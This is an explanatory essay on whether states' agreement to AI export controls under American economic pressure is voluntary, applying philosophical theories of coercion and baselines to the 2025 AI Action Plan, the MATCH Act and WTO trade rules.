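# Economic pressure and states' voluntary agreement to AI controls

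## Agreements on AI controls and the pressure behind them

AI controls are rules that a state adopts on artificial intelligence or the inputs needed to build it. Governments adopt many of these rules on their own initiative and others at the request of a foreign government. The government that asks often provides advanced chips, a large export market or military protection that the other country depends on. This dependence gives it leverage, meaning the power to make the other state suffer for refusing. A state that agrees under these conditions may have wanted the rule anyway, or it may have agreed because refusing would have done it too much harm. The agreement looks the same either way, and much of the dispute between allies over AI controls is about which reason applied.

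The United States made a prominent request of this kind on 23 July 2025, when the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, a set of policy recommendations for federal agencies. In the plan, the White House promised American AI technology to countries that join an American-led alliance, called on allies to follow American export controls, and named penalties for allies that supply what the United States withholds.

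### The controls and the trade terms

Many of the requests concern hardware. Large AI models run on specialised chips, and only a few companies build the machines that make those chips. One is ASML, a Dutch company that dominates the market for advanced lithography systems, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. American officials have therefore asked other governments to restrict sales of chipmaking machines as well as chips. Scott (2025), in *Washington's Quest for AI Dominance*, recalled that the Biden administration put heavy pressure on the Netherlands and Japan to do this. The restrictions can also cover maintenance. *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece*, a Foundation for American Innovation essay in favour of stricter controls, lists calibration, software updates and field support, which precision machines need to keep running.

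Safety rules for models are another kind of AI control. A government might require developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, or to report accidents. In the Action Plan, the White House supported a related measure. It wanted allies to adopt screening of customers who order synthetic DNA, to guard against people who use AI to design pathogens. On general AI rules, however, it complained that international bodies had proposed "burdensome regulations" and told American diplomats to argue for approaches that promote innovation. So a state can also come under pressure not to adopt AI controls.

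A state may also agree to exclude certain suppliers or customers. Scott also noted that, during the first Trump administration, American diplomats pressed Western allies to give up contracts with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. The Action Plan similarly says that allies should stop America's adversaries from supplying the allies' defence industries or buying controlling stakes in them.

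Four instruments recur in these dealings. An export licence is government permission that a seller needs before shipping a controlled item to a given buyer or country. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides on applications. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), a briefing for companies, reports that shipments of advanced AI chips to about 40 countries already needed a licence before November 2026. The Entity List is the Commerce Department's register of foreign companies, organisations and people that it regards as a risk to national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send them controlled items, and applications often fail.

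The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to goods that companies make abroad with American technology. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, Dutch lithography machines and Japanese etching machines all rely on some American technology, so the United States itself claims the right to restrict their sale. A company that ignores the restriction risks fines, seizure of its assets and loss of access to American technology. A tariff is a tax on imports, and a secondary tariff falls on one country's goods because of that country's dealings with another. For instance, the United States could tax imports from an ally because the ally's firms sold machines to China.

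### Offers and threats in the AI Action Plan

Philosophers use "proposal" for a statement of what one party will do if the other complies and what it will do if the other refuses. Roughly, a proposal is a threat if refusing it leaves the other party worse off, and an offer if not. The Action Plan's chapter on diplomacy contains both, sometimes within a few lines of each other. The quotations below come from AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial plain-text copy in a database of AI laws and policies.

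The passage on exports reads as an offer to sell the full range of American AI technology, from hardware and models to applications and standards, to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". The passage sets no penalty for countries that stay out; they simply go without the package. Under an order that the President signed on the same day, selected export packages can draw on federal loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance, according to Baker McKenzie's *What the New White House AI Action Plan and Executive Order Mean*. Federal agencies should help to close deals that meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards", so a buyer accepts some AI controls as a condition of the purchase.

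The language changes under the heading "Align Protection Measures Globally", where the White House wrote that America should encourage partners and allies to follow its controls and "not backfill", meaning that their firms should not take over orders American firms have to turn down. The next sentence begins "If they do" and recommends penalties, among them the foreign direct product rule and secondary tariffs. Grammatically, "If they do" could refer to allies that follow the controls, but in context it must mean allies that backfill. The stated purpose is "greater international alignment", so the penalties are meant to change allied policy as well as to stop particular shipments. Crowell & Moring's *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, aptly uses the word "threatening" for this passage.

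Some of the recommendations are harder to classify. The State Department should draw up a plan to "induce key allies" to adopt complementary export controls, which could involve rewards or penalties. The Commerce and Defense Departments should coordinate with allies "to ensure that they adopt U.S. export controls", which leaves little room for an ally to decline. The White House also wanted agreements among small groups of countries to encompass "existing U.S. controls and all future controls". The wording is clumsy, but it seems to mean that allies would be accepting rules that nobody has written yet.

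Readers at the time disagreed about the balance between reward and pressure. Baker McKenzie's lawyers saw a "carrot and stick" strategy. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published a comment under the heading "all sticks, few carrots", arguing that America's own export controls limit the rewards it can deliver. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) goes further and treats the offer itself as a problem, because a country that builds on American hardware, models and standards ties itself into a system it does not run. That dependence could give America leverage, since a country that accepts the package this year may find it harder to refuse the next request. The White House was clearly aware of this, as one of its arguments for exporting was that rivals would otherwise make America's allies dependent on *their* technology.

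The Action Plan had no legal force of its own, so agencies had to act before it could affect an ally. In April 2026 a bipartisan group in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the bill would give allies 150 days to adopt controls on chipmaking equipment equivalent to America's, after which the United States would expand the foreign direct product rule. The bill would penalise an ally that supplies such equipment simply for leaving its own law unchanged, whereas under the Action Plan's text an ally incurs the penalty by backfilling. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of November 2026, when the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told his parliament that a link to the annual defence bill had made adoption much more likely. *Roundup*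 (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quotes him as saying that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it".

### Why governments seek agreement

The United States can apply its own rules to foreign goods, but supporters of the MATCH Act clearly think it is still worth asking allies to cooperate. In the Foundation for American Innovation's account, the Commerce and State Departments must negotiate with allies from the start, and the foreign direct product rule applies only if the talks fail.

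Agreement matters partly because it binds the state. A treaty usually creates duties only for the states that join it. Few AI controls are treaties, though, and the White House said in the Action Plan that it did not want to rely on treaty bodies alone. More often, a state that agrees changes its own export law, which its customs officers and courts then enforce. The foreign direct product rule does not oblige the Dutch government to help. It applies to a company such as ASML, and only because ASML's machines rely on American technology, while a Dutch export control covers the machines whatever technology they contain.

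Agreement also improves compliance. The United States does not control the whole supply chain, and the opening findings of the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) acknowledge that the advantage in chipmaking technology belongs to "the United States and its allies". If allies do not join an American ban, the sale goes to a competitor. In CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a commentary on the plan by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, Ruby Scanlon pointed out that American firms that lose such sales also lose revenue they would have put into research, and that export controls work best when partners share them. Her colleague Emily Kilcrease called extraterritorial controls the hardest to enforce and the easiest to circumvent. She wrote that allies already know about the threat, and she would have preferred more rewards, such as faster licensing for countries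 that tighten their own controls. These are expert judgements, not measurements, but the researchers' doubts about the method carry some weight because they broadly share the policy's aim.

Governments also use agreements to argue that controls are legitimate, because a rule that one country writes for its own advantage looks less self-serving once other countries have adopted it. In November 2026, ten governments in Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on technology supply chains, signed a declaration. The accompanying statement, printed in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), referred to "shared principles". Opponents can argue that controls lack legitimacy when allies have not agreed to them. After a meeting of European trade ministers on the MATCH Act, the EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Xinhua's *European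 allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) quotes the remark from reporting by Politico. Sefcovic also offered the United States more coordination, on an equal footing.

### Why legitimacy depends on voluntariness

An agreement can be binding, and states can comply with it, even if they signed under considerable pressure. A customs officer enforces the law whatever the minister felt when signing it, although a reluctant government may employ fewer officers. But the appeal to legitimacy works only if the agreement was voluntary, meaning that the state did not agree merely because every alternative was unacceptable. There are two reasons for this, and one can hold without the other.

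One reason concerns evidence. A signature tells outsiders something about a rule only if governments that dislike the rule tend not to sign. In terms of probability:

odds that the state favours the rule, after it signs = odds before × P(signs if it favours the rule) / P(signs if it opposes the rule)

As an invented example, suppose outsiders think a state is equally likely to favour or oppose a rule. A government in favour signs with probability 0.9, and a government against signs with probability 0.1. A signature then multiplies the odds that the state favours the rule by nine, so outsiders should be 90% confident that it does. If the penalty for not signing is so severe that governments against the rule sign with probability 0.8, the multiplier falls to about 1.1 and the confidence to 53%. The signature is then almost no evidence that the state favours the rule, even though the text of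 the agreement is the same.

A generous reward would affect a government's calculation in the same way. A government that dislikes a rule may sign it to get cheap chips, and its signature then shows only that it preferred the whole bargain to no bargain, not that it thought the rule was good. Agreement must therefore be voluntary to count as evidence that a government approves of a rule, but being voluntary is not enough.

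The other reason concerns permission. Consent can make it acceptable to do to someone what would otherwise wrong them, as when a patient consents to surgery, and a state's consent may likewise answer the complaint that a foreign government has no business regulating its companies. Rewards weaken permission less than they weaken evidence that a rule is good. Most people think a patient who joins a medical trial for a fee has consented, but one who joins at gunpoint has not. An agreement that a state made in exchange for a large reward can therefore give permission while proving little about the rule's merits. If the state agreed because it had no acceptable alternative, the agreement is doubtful both as permission and as evidence. The rule might still be a good one, but its defenders would have to show that from its content rather than from the list of signatories.

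### The levers and the questions

Governments can apply pressure through chips, market access and military protection. Chips are the most specific to AI. The United States can grant or withhold licences for the processors that data centres need, and its rule of November 2026 added licence requirements for five more countries. Exporters need customers, so a government can also impose a tariff or attach conditions to market access, as the European Union does when it applies its AI Act to foreign companies that sell there. The Netherlands is a NATO member, and Japan and South Korea have defence treaties with the United States, so they may be more inclined to accept an American request even if no official mentions troops. A state can face all three kinds of pressure at once. Dependence can also be mutual, since chipmakers everywhere, including American ones, need machines from the Dutch company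 ASML.

Judging an agreement made under economic pressure requires asking whether the proposal was a threat, whether the state could reasonably have refused, and what the answers imply for the agreement. People who argue about such agreements tend to answer one of these questions and assume they have answered the others.

The dispute over the MATCH Act shows why that is a mistake. Whether the bill threatens the Netherlands depends on what it is compared with. Dutch ministers compare it with a situation in which their country decides on its own exports. An American legislator may reply that the machines contain American technology and that nobody has a right to it, in which case continued access was always a favour. Even if the Dutch are right that the bill is a threat, it doesn't follow that they had to give in. States can bear the consequences of resisting some threats, and the Dutch government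 has so far answered this one by lobbying against it in public. Conversely, a country with no other source of advanced chips might be unable to turn down a friendly offer. Even if a state faced a threat and had no reasonable way to refuse, a lawyer could find that the agreement binds it, and a moral philosopher could defend the pressure if the rule prevented a catastrophe.

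## How a baseline separates a threat from an offer

The two sides in the dispute over the MATCH Act compare the bill with different situations. Philosophers call the situation used in such a comparison the baseline. Most of their work on the subject goes back to "Coercion", a 1969 essay by the American philosopher Robert Nozick.

### Nozick's conditions

Nozick wanted to state exactly when one party coerces another by means of a proposal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his answer. With a supplier and a dependent state in place of his letters, the supplier coerces the state into not doing something, such as selling machines to China, if and only if:

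1. the supplier aims to keep the state from doing it;
2. the supplier communicates a claim to the state;
3. according to the claim, the supplier will respond to the sale with some consequence that makes selling less desirable to the state than not selling;
4. the state finds the claim credible;
5. the state does not sell;
6. part of the state's reason for not selling is to make the consequence less likely.

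The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* explains that Nozick meant his conditions for coercion to cover pressure to do something, such as adopting a safety rule, as well as pressure not to do something.

Coercion requires the state to comply, so a threat that a government defies is at most attempted coercion. By this definition, the United States has not coerced the Netherlands with the MATCH Act, which Dutch ministers still oppose. The encyclopedia entry questions whether this distinction matters so much, since success can depend on just the target's mood that day. The philosopher Grant Lamond separates coercion, which succeeds, from coerciveness, which is a quality of the attempt. A government that adopts a control entirely for its own reasons has not been coerced either, even if it was threatened the week before.

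So far the conditions fit a shopkeeper almost as well as a robber. A shopkeeper also announces a consequence (no goods) that makes one option (not paying) less attractive. Both proposals have the form "I will do this if and only if you do that", so each says what will happen if the recipient complies and what will happen if she refuses. We can classify a proposal by comparing the outcome she likes less with the baseline. A robber's victim will suffer harm if she keeps her purse, and people who keep their purses normally suffer no harm, so the robber is making a threat. A shopkeeper's customer will get no goods if he keeps his money, and people don't normally get goods for free, so the shopkeeper is making an offer.

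### When the expected and moral baselines diverge

Nozick described his baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". The phrase is ambiguous, because expecting something can mean predicting it or thinking it right. The expected baseline is what would normally have happened to the recipient without the proposal, while the moral baseline is what the proposer owes the recipient, whatever normally happens. The robber's victim could both predict that nobody would attack her and demand it as a right, so the choice of baseline makes no difference in her case.

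Nozick gave two cases in which the choice of baseline determines whether a proposal is a threat or an offer. In the first, a slave owner who beats his slave every morning for no particular reason says he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave performs some task. This is an offer against the expected baseline, because a slave who refuses gets the beating he was going to get anyway. Against the moral baseline it is a threat, because the owner ought not to beat him at all. In the second case, a drug dealer tells an addict who regularly buys from him that he will stop selling to him unless the addict beats someone up. This is a threat against the expected baseline, because the addict normally gets his drugs for money and would be worse off than expected if he refused. Against the moral baseline it is an offer, because no dealer owes anyone a supply of illegal drugs.

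Most people would say that the slave and the addict both face threats, but no single baseline classifies both proposals that way. When the usual course of events differs from the morally expected one, Nozick uses whichever the recipient prefers as the baseline. The slave would rather not be beaten, and the addict would rather keep his usual supply, so both proposals count as threats.

The rule fits the cases, but it is hard to say why the recipient's preference should decide the matter. According to Kiener's article *Coercion* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Lyons criticised Nozick on this point in 1975. A recipient will usually prefer whichever baseline is better for it, so the rule tends to classify disputed cases as threats. Michael Gorr instead argued that if preferences matter when the baselines diverge, they should matter in every case. But people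 can prefer almost anything. Customers would prefer free electricity, so on Gorr's view a company that cuts off people who don't pay seems to be coercing them, which few of us believe.

Lyons also thought that some offers coerce, and his formula for identifying them used both baselines. Roughly, an offer coerces a reluctant recipient if the recipient had a right to the benefit on easier terms, or would have got it on easier terms had the proposer not seen a chance to bargain. The second condition covers a supplier that would have kept selling chips as usual had it not noticed that it could ask for an export control in return. Lyons later conceded that two odd counterexamples threatened his formula, and he began to look for an alternative to defining coercion.

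### Frankfurt's merchant

Harry Frankfurt, another American philosopher, objected to the expected baseline. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, describes his example of a merchant who raises his prices. Customers who refuse to pay go without goods they could normally have bought for less. They are worse off than they expected to be, but the merchant has only made them a worse offer.

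A defender of Nozick could answer that customers expect prices to move, so the normal course of events already includes increases. That seems right for most goods, but then somebody has to decide which changes are normal. A chip buyer that has seen licensing rules change several times might have to treat the next change as part of the expected baseline, and then no tightening would count as a threat.

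Frankfurt proposed instead to subtract the proposer's intervention and ask what would have happened without it. If the recipient is worse off with the intervention than without it, the proposal is a threat. On its own this would make every refusal to provide a benefit harmless. Frankfurt therefore added that withholding a benefit can be a threat when the proposer has the recipient in his power, which requires three things:

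- the recipient cannot readily get the benefit from anyone else;
- the recipient needs it to avoid a serious loss of welfare;
- the proposer demands an unfair or improper price.

The drug dealer meets all three conditions, because the addict depends on him, needs the drugs and must commit an assault to get them. The merchant usually doesn't, since his customers can go to another shop.

The requirement of an unfair price reintroduces a moral judgement. In Frankfurt's example, a judge tells a convicted thief that he will go to prison for ten years unless he pays a fine of fifty dollars. This is a threat of prison, but it is also an offer, because the judge could fairly have asked for much more. An American official might similarly say that an export control is a modest price for the best processors in the world. A foreign minister who thinks his country's export law is none of the supplier's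 business would consider any such price improper.

In the later and better-known part of his essay, Frankfurt used a much stricter idea of coercion. He held that a person who hands over a wallet because it is the sensible thing to do acts under duress, but still makes a choice and is responsible for it. Coercion in the strict sense requires a motive that the victim cannot control, as when a man with a pathological terror of bees will do anything to avoid a sting. This standard is hard to apply to a cabinet that has asked its economists to estimate the cost of each option. Frankfurt's conditions for having someone in one's power are more useful for dealings between governments.

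### Wertheimer's two-part test

Alan Wertheimer gave the most influential moral account in his book *Coercion* (1987). On his view, one party coerces another only if two things are true:

- the recipient has no reasonable choice but to accept;
- the proposer will leave the recipient worse off than it has a right to be, in relation to the proposer, if it refuses.

Gauthier's *Just Bargains* describes the examples that Wertheimer used to defend comparing a proposal with what a person has a right to. A lifeguard sees a swimmer in trouble and demands a large payment before he will help. The swimmer is better off with this proposal than with no help, but lifeguards have a duty to rescue people, so the proposal is a threat. A prosecutor tells a defendant that she will face trial for a serious crime unless she pleads guilty to a lesser one. The defendant is worse off than before the prosecutor got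 involved, but she has no right to escape prosecution, so the plea bargain does not coerce her.

Each half of the test excludes cases that the other would let in. If someone threatens to trample your flowers unless you kill a stranger, he is threatening to violate your rights, but you can reasonably refuse. When a surgeon tells a patient with gangrene that she will probably die without an amputation, she has no reasonable choice but to agree. Yet the surgeon isn't depriving her of anything he owes her, and nobody would call her consent invalid. A government can likewise have no reasonable alternative and still have received only an offer, though what makes an alternative reasonable for a state is a large question in its own right.

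Wertheimer's most contested example is a millionaire who offers to pay for a child's life-saving operation if the mother becomes his mistress. The state will not pay, and the mother has no other way to save her child. Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, thought the offer was coercive because it left her with no acceptable choice. Wertheimer disagreed, arguing that the millionaire has no duty to pay for the operation and so does not threaten to deprive her of anything.

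Gauthier thinks Wertheimer reaches this conclusion too quickly. The gangrene patient would most like to live and keep her leg, but biology rules that out. The mother's obstacle is a public decision not to fund the operation, and Wertheimer simply assumes that she has no right to health care. Gauthier adds that permitting such bargains can make the background conditions worse, because the people who take them are the ones least able to negotiate. Wertheimer had partly anticipated this, accepting that there is a case for banning exploitative deals if they reduce the pressure to correct unjust inequalities.

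A state may have only one possible supplier of chips because the technology is difficult or because governments have closed off the alternatives. The reason matters because, as David Zimmerman argued, an offer can coerce when the proposer itself keeps the recipient from something better.

*Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a handout from the same ethics course, lists three baselines that Wertheimer considered: the expected baseline, the moral baseline, and a "phenomenological" one, which is how the recipient experiences the proposal. He did not claim that any one of them suits every purpose. If a passer-by demands ten thousand dollars to save a drowning man, the proposal is an offer by the expected baseline, because the man would otherwise drown, but a threat by the moral baseline if the passer-by had a duty to save him. According to the Stanford encyclopedia's notes, however, Wertheimer's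 analysis requires a moral baseline to decide whether coercion was wrong or whether it reduces the victim's responsibility.

### One proposal, several baselines

A hypothetical example shows how the choice of baseline can change whether a proposal counts as a threat or an offer. A state buys advanced chips from a foreign supplier and stands at 100 on a scale of national welfare. The supplier asks it to adopt an export control. If the state agrees, lost sales will lower its welfare to 85. If it refuses, the supplier will cut off its chips, and its welfare will fall to 40.

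Write *b* for the baseline, *r* for the state's position if it refuses and *a* for its position if it accepts. Then:

- the proposal is a threat if *r* < *b*;
- it is an offer if *r* = *b* and *a* > *b*.

Here *r* is 40 and *a* is 85. Everything therefore depends on *b*.

| Baseline | Value of *b* | Position after refusing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected: supply would have continued | 100 | 60 below the baseline | Threat |
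| Moral: the supplier owes nothing | 40 | At the baseline | Offer |
| Moral: the supplier owes a year's notice | 60 | 20 below the baseline | Threat |
| Moral: the supplier promised full supply | 100 | 60 below the baseline | Threat |

If the supplier owes the state nothing, the two baselines are 100 and 40. Nozick's rule uses the baseline the state prefers. The state would rather keep its chips, so the proposal is a threat. Wertheimer would call it an offer, however badly the state would suffer at 40. Frankfurt's method gives no clear answer, because "the supplier's intervention" could mean either the new demand or the supplier's chip sales as a whole. Without the demand, the state would be at 100, but if the supplier had never sold it any chips, it would be at 40.

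A moral baseline can fall between the two extremes, as in the row for a year's notice. A supplier might have no duty to sell forever but still have a duty not to stop overnight. Breaking even a small duty is enough to make a threat, provided the state would be better off if the supplier met that duty than it would be after refusing.

The state's reason to comply is equally strong on either baseline, because accepting is better than refusing by 85 − 40 = 45. The philosopher Hillel Steiner made the general point that a proposal's force depends only on how much better complying is than not complying. Suppose a second state has never had advanced chips and stands at 40. The supplier offers it access in return for the same control, which would raise it to 85. This state also gains 45 by agreeing, and its ministers may find the proposal just as hard to turn down, but it is an offer on either baseline,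 assuming again that the supplier owes the state nothing.

The newcomer government is glad to hear the supplier's proposal, while the established customer would rather not have heard it. Such reluctance is a useful sign of a threat, but not a reliable one, because a threat can also be welcome, as the owner's proposal might be to Nozick's slave.

### Mixed proposals

Governments often promise a reward for complying and a penalty for refusing in the same proposal, which Steiner called a "throffer". Under Steiner's definition, the recipient ends up above the baseline (*b*) if it complies (*a*) and below it if it refuses (*r*), so that *r* < *b* < *a*.

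Suppose the supplier adds a reward worth 25, such as cheap loans for data centres. The state now gets 110 if it adopts the control and still falls to 40 if it refuses. This proposal is mixed because one outcome is above the expected baseline of 100 and the other is below it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts all such proposals as threats by comparing the less attractive outcome with the baseline. But if the supplier owes the state nothing, the moral baseline is 40 and the package is a generous offer.

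One can test whether the penalty matters by asking if the state would still agree without it. With a reward worth 25, it would, because complying would leave it at 110, compared with 100 if it declined. The threat may then have been unnecessary. With a reward worth only 10, complying would leave the state at 95, so without the penalty it would decline and keep its chips. The penalty is then decisive, even if the supplier's press release focuses on the loans.

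By Steiner's definition, the version with the small reward isn't a mixed proposal, because the state ends up below 100 either way. Robert Stevens thought this was a mistake. In his example, someone says he will give you a handful of beans for your cow, and kill you if you refuse. You would rather keep the cow, but the proposal still contains a reward of sorts. Stevens compared each option with what it would have been worth had nobody made a proposal. Here the proposal raises the value of adopting the control from 85 to 95 and lowers the value of refusing from 100 to 40, so Stevens would call it mixed.

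Whether pressure is called a threat or an offer matters less than whether the state would still have agreed without the penalty, but testing this takes numbers that outsiders rarely have. The AI Action Plan, for example, describes an export package for allies in one passage and tariffs in another. If an ally reads the plan and then tightens its export law, even its own ministers may disagree about which passage persuaded them.

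### Whether a moral baseline assumes the answer

Kiener reports three complaints about accounts that use a moral baseline: they make the concept of coercion redundant, argue in a circle, and get the order of explanation backwards. The dispute over chips illustrates all three. An American legislator who holds that nobody has a right to American technology will infer that the baseline is 40, that the proposal is an offer, and that the ally's agreement is therefore voluntary. But the ally disputed the claim about rights from the start. Talk of threats and offers adds nothing to that disagreement, although it makes the legislator's conclusion sound like a finding.

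Justified threats are also a problem for moral accounts. Most people would say that a police officer who tells a gunman "drop the gun or I will shoot" is coercing him, and is right to do so. But if threats coerce only when they are wrongful, the officer isn't coercing anyone, because he has every right to make the threat and the gunman has no right to keep pointing the gun.

Defenders of moral baselines can reasonably answer the charge of circularity by showing that the premise has independent support. We know that the lifeguard's job requires him to rescue the swimmer before he asks for money. A supply contract or a treaty could likewise establish what a supplier owes before anyone asks whether its proposal is a threat. Without such a source, the objection succeeds, because calling the proposal an offer only restates the claim that the supplier was entitled to make it.

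Defenders of moral baselines also point out that a baseline of what normally happens can't separate some cases. One employer says "sleep with me or I will fire you" and another says "do your work or I will fire you". Both employees would normally keep their jobs, so both are worse off than expected if they refuse. Only a judgement about what an employer may demand separates the two cases. Kiener notes that philosophers who avoid moral baselines often admit that they can't directly explain when coercion makes consent invalid.

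Part of the difficulty is that the word "coercion" is used for several purposes. The legal philosopher Mitchell Berman doubted that a single idea of coercion could serve them all. A threat to break someone's window is a wrongful interference, but it wouldn't excuse the owner for killing someone to avoid it, and it might not invalidate a contract signed because of it, since the owner could have refused and claimed compensation. In the chip example, reporting both verdicts is therefore more informative than choosing one. The state faces a threat relative to what it expected, but an offer if the supplier owes it nothing. Two governments that disagree can then at least see that they are arguing about what the supplier owes.

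### Hale and the 2026 reply

Robert Hale, a law professor at Columbia University, argued in 1923 that ordinary bargaining is coercive on both sides. A factory owner has the right to keep others out, which the police will enforce. He can therefore let people in on his own terms, and workers who need a wage must accept them or find another owner. The workers coerce him in turn by withholding their labour. Hale thought that transferring the factory to public officials would move this power to different people without reducing the total. He insisted that he was describing coercion rather than condemning it.

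Hale's argument fits chips rather well. A supplier that can stop exports uses legal power to exclude a buyer, and a country whose companies make irreplaceable machines can do the same in return. By his reasoning, the Netherlands and the United States coerce each other whenever they negotiate, and no baseline will show that one of them is the aggressor.

The philosopher Matt Zwolinski replied to Hale and his modern followers in *Are markets coercive?* (2026). His main example is a person who declines to donate a kidney. The law also protects our right to keep others away from our bodies, so by Hale's reasoning this person coerces the patient who will die without the kidney. Zwolinski takes this conclusion as a sign that the reasoning is flawed.

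He argues that the problem is Hale's lack of a usable baseline. Every arrangement restricts someone's options compared with some other imaginable arrangement. In the worked example, one could imagine a world in which the supplier gives its chips away and the state stands at 120. Selling chips at the market price would be coercive compared with that world. If any possible world can be the baseline, every proposal is a threat, and the word no longer distinguishes threats from offers.

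A follower of Hale can accept this, since Hale never meant "coercion" to single out the bad bargains. But the follower then can't use the word to complain about particular bargains, including those involving export controls.

Zwolinski proposes first identifying coercion as a plain fact and then weighing how much it matters. Coercion occurs, on his account, when someone uses power backed by institutions to restrict another's options. How much it matters depends on how important the lost options are, what alternatives remain and how direct the compulsion is. A worker with no other income in a town with one employer is in a serious position, while one who can choose among dozens of employers is not. Similarly, a government that loses its only source of chips for hospitals and power grids would have a stronger complaint than one that has to wait six months for a faster model.

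This refutes Hale's claim that coercion has no degrees. It doesn't restore the line between threats and offers, because Zwolinski's scale measures how serious a restriction is, not whether it leaves the state below a baseline. Hale was also right that the law helps to create the position a party falls back to when it refuses. In the worked example, the state falls back to 40 because the supplier's government forbids its companies to sell, although they would presumably be happy to. Anyone who defends 40 as the moral baseline therefore has to defend the ban, because 40 isn't simply what the state would have had if everyone had left it alone.

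### Anderson on the power to enforce

Scott Anderson, who also wrote the Stanford encyclopedia's entry, thinks the debate about baselines should focus on what the coercer does. Nozick and his successors study the pressure a victim feels. *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson 2010) says that a powerful party coerces another when it uses its much greater power to constrain what the other can do. Prison is a clear case, although Nozick's conditions leave out direct force. An earlier article by Anderson, *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, observes that a bookseller who raises his prices could meet Nozick's conditions for a coercer. Those conditions don't adequately specify what makes a robber able to carry out his threat.

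Anderson fills the gap by asking why a threat is credible. Suppose Smith threatens to smash Jones's car with a sledgehammer unless Jones pays him fifty dollars. We need to know why Jones can't lock the car in a garage, what Smith would lose by carrying out the threat, whether Jones could retaliate, and why he can't call the police. The same questions apply to states. A government might have a stockpile of chips or another seller. The supplier would lose revenue by cutting the government off. The government might control something the supplier needs, or belong to a bloc that would defend it.

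Anderson writes that a refusal to trade can coerce when one party, or a few acting together, can keep someone from goods needed for a wide range of activities or for a few crucial ones. He lists food, water, land, housing, banking, education, medical care and employment, and considers such monopolies relatively rare. Where there are many sellers, a refusal to trade is more of an inconvenience. His list doesn't include chips. Refusing to sell a state the most advanced chips could be coercive if its economy depends on them and it can't buy them elsewhere, but a state that wants them for prestige would have a weak claim that it was coerced.

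An advantage of his account is that we can apply it without first settling questions about rights. On his account, a police officer and a robber both coerce, and which of them is justified is a separate question. The United States could likewise admit to coercing an ally and argue that it had a good enough reason.

It is less clear that Anderson can do without a baseline. A monopoly supplier may sell to everyone on ordinary terms for decades, and Anderson agrees that having power is not the same as using it. To say that the supplier has begun to use its power, we must compare its new terms with something. Anderson himself mentions access to goods "on terms that are in line with their true, underlying costs", which is a baseline, though he does not call it one. He also distinguishes a person who finds someone trapped in a hole from one who dug the hole and pushed him in. Drawing that distinction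 means comparing the victim's position with what it would have been if the other person had done nothing. Anderson's account can show that a supplier used its power, but he allows that duress in contract law depends on norms, so the account would not settle whether the resulting agreement is valid.

His questions about power are still useful because the worked example assumed that refusing would leave the state at 40. The baseline determines what to compare 40 with, but the state will fall that far only if the supplier can and will carry out its threat and the state has no good way to respond. A government that could buy most of its chips elsewhere might refuse and end up at 80. Against an expected baseline of 100, it would still have received a threat, but it would gain only 5 by giving in.

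## Choosing the baseline for relations between states

Between states, the expected baseline depends mainly on past practice. The moral baseline depends mostly on treaties, since few people think one country has a general duty to keep another prosperous. Both baselines differ a lot between access to markets, the supply of chips and military protection.

### Market access

Trade in goods has the most detailed rules. Most trading nations belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose main agreement on goods is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Under Article II, each member lists a maximum tariff, or binding, for each product. Many members charge less than the maximum, so exporters often expect a lower tariff than they have a right to.

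Suppose a country has bound its tariff on electronics at a maximum of 5% but charges 2%, and it says it will raise the tariff to 5% unless a trading partner adopts an export control. The partner's exporters would be worse off than they expected, but the country would still be keeping its promise. If it threatened to charge 15% instead, it would be threatening to break that promise, and this would count as a threat on the moral baseline too.

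Even the increase to 5% would be a problem if it applied to only one partner. Article I requires most-favoured-nation treatment, which means a member must extend any advantage it gives to one country's goods "immediately and unconditionally" to similar goods from all other members. The rule has exceptions, notably for free-trade agreements, but a secondary tariff conflicts with it almost by definition.

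A member accused of breaking these rules can invoke the security exception in Article XXI. It covers action that a member "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, if the action concerns nuclear materials, arms or military supplies, or is taken during a war or another emergency in international relations. The United States has long argued that "considers" leaves the whole judgement to the member taking the action. WTO panels have disagreed. In 2019 a panel ruling on Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit held that it could check whether an emergency existed and whether the restrictions were plausibly connected to it. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine clearly qualified as an emergency. In 2022 another panel rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which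 has lacked enough members to hear cases since December 2019, so the ruling has had no effect.

If the American reading is right, a tariff binding gives little protection to a state under pressure over AI controls, because the other government can call the matter one of security and charge what it likes. On the panels' reading, a government that taxed an ally's cars because the ally's firms sold machines to China would have to show both an emergency and a believable link between the emergency and the tax, which would be hard.

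Weak enforcement matters less for the moral baseline than for what a state can expect. A government is still obliged to keep a tariff binding that no one can enforce, just as a borrower still owes money when the courts are closed. The binding is also the kind of independent evidence that a moral baseline needs, because both governments accepted it before anyone mentioned AI. But since 2025 the United States has charged many trading partners well above its bound rates, so a trade minister would have been naive to expect the bound rate when budgeting in 2026.

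### Chips

Buyers of chips have less to rely on. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a state may end trade relations when it sees fit, unless a treaty or another specific obligation requires it to continue. The Court found that the American embargo on Nicaragua broke a commercial treaty the two countries had signed in 1956.

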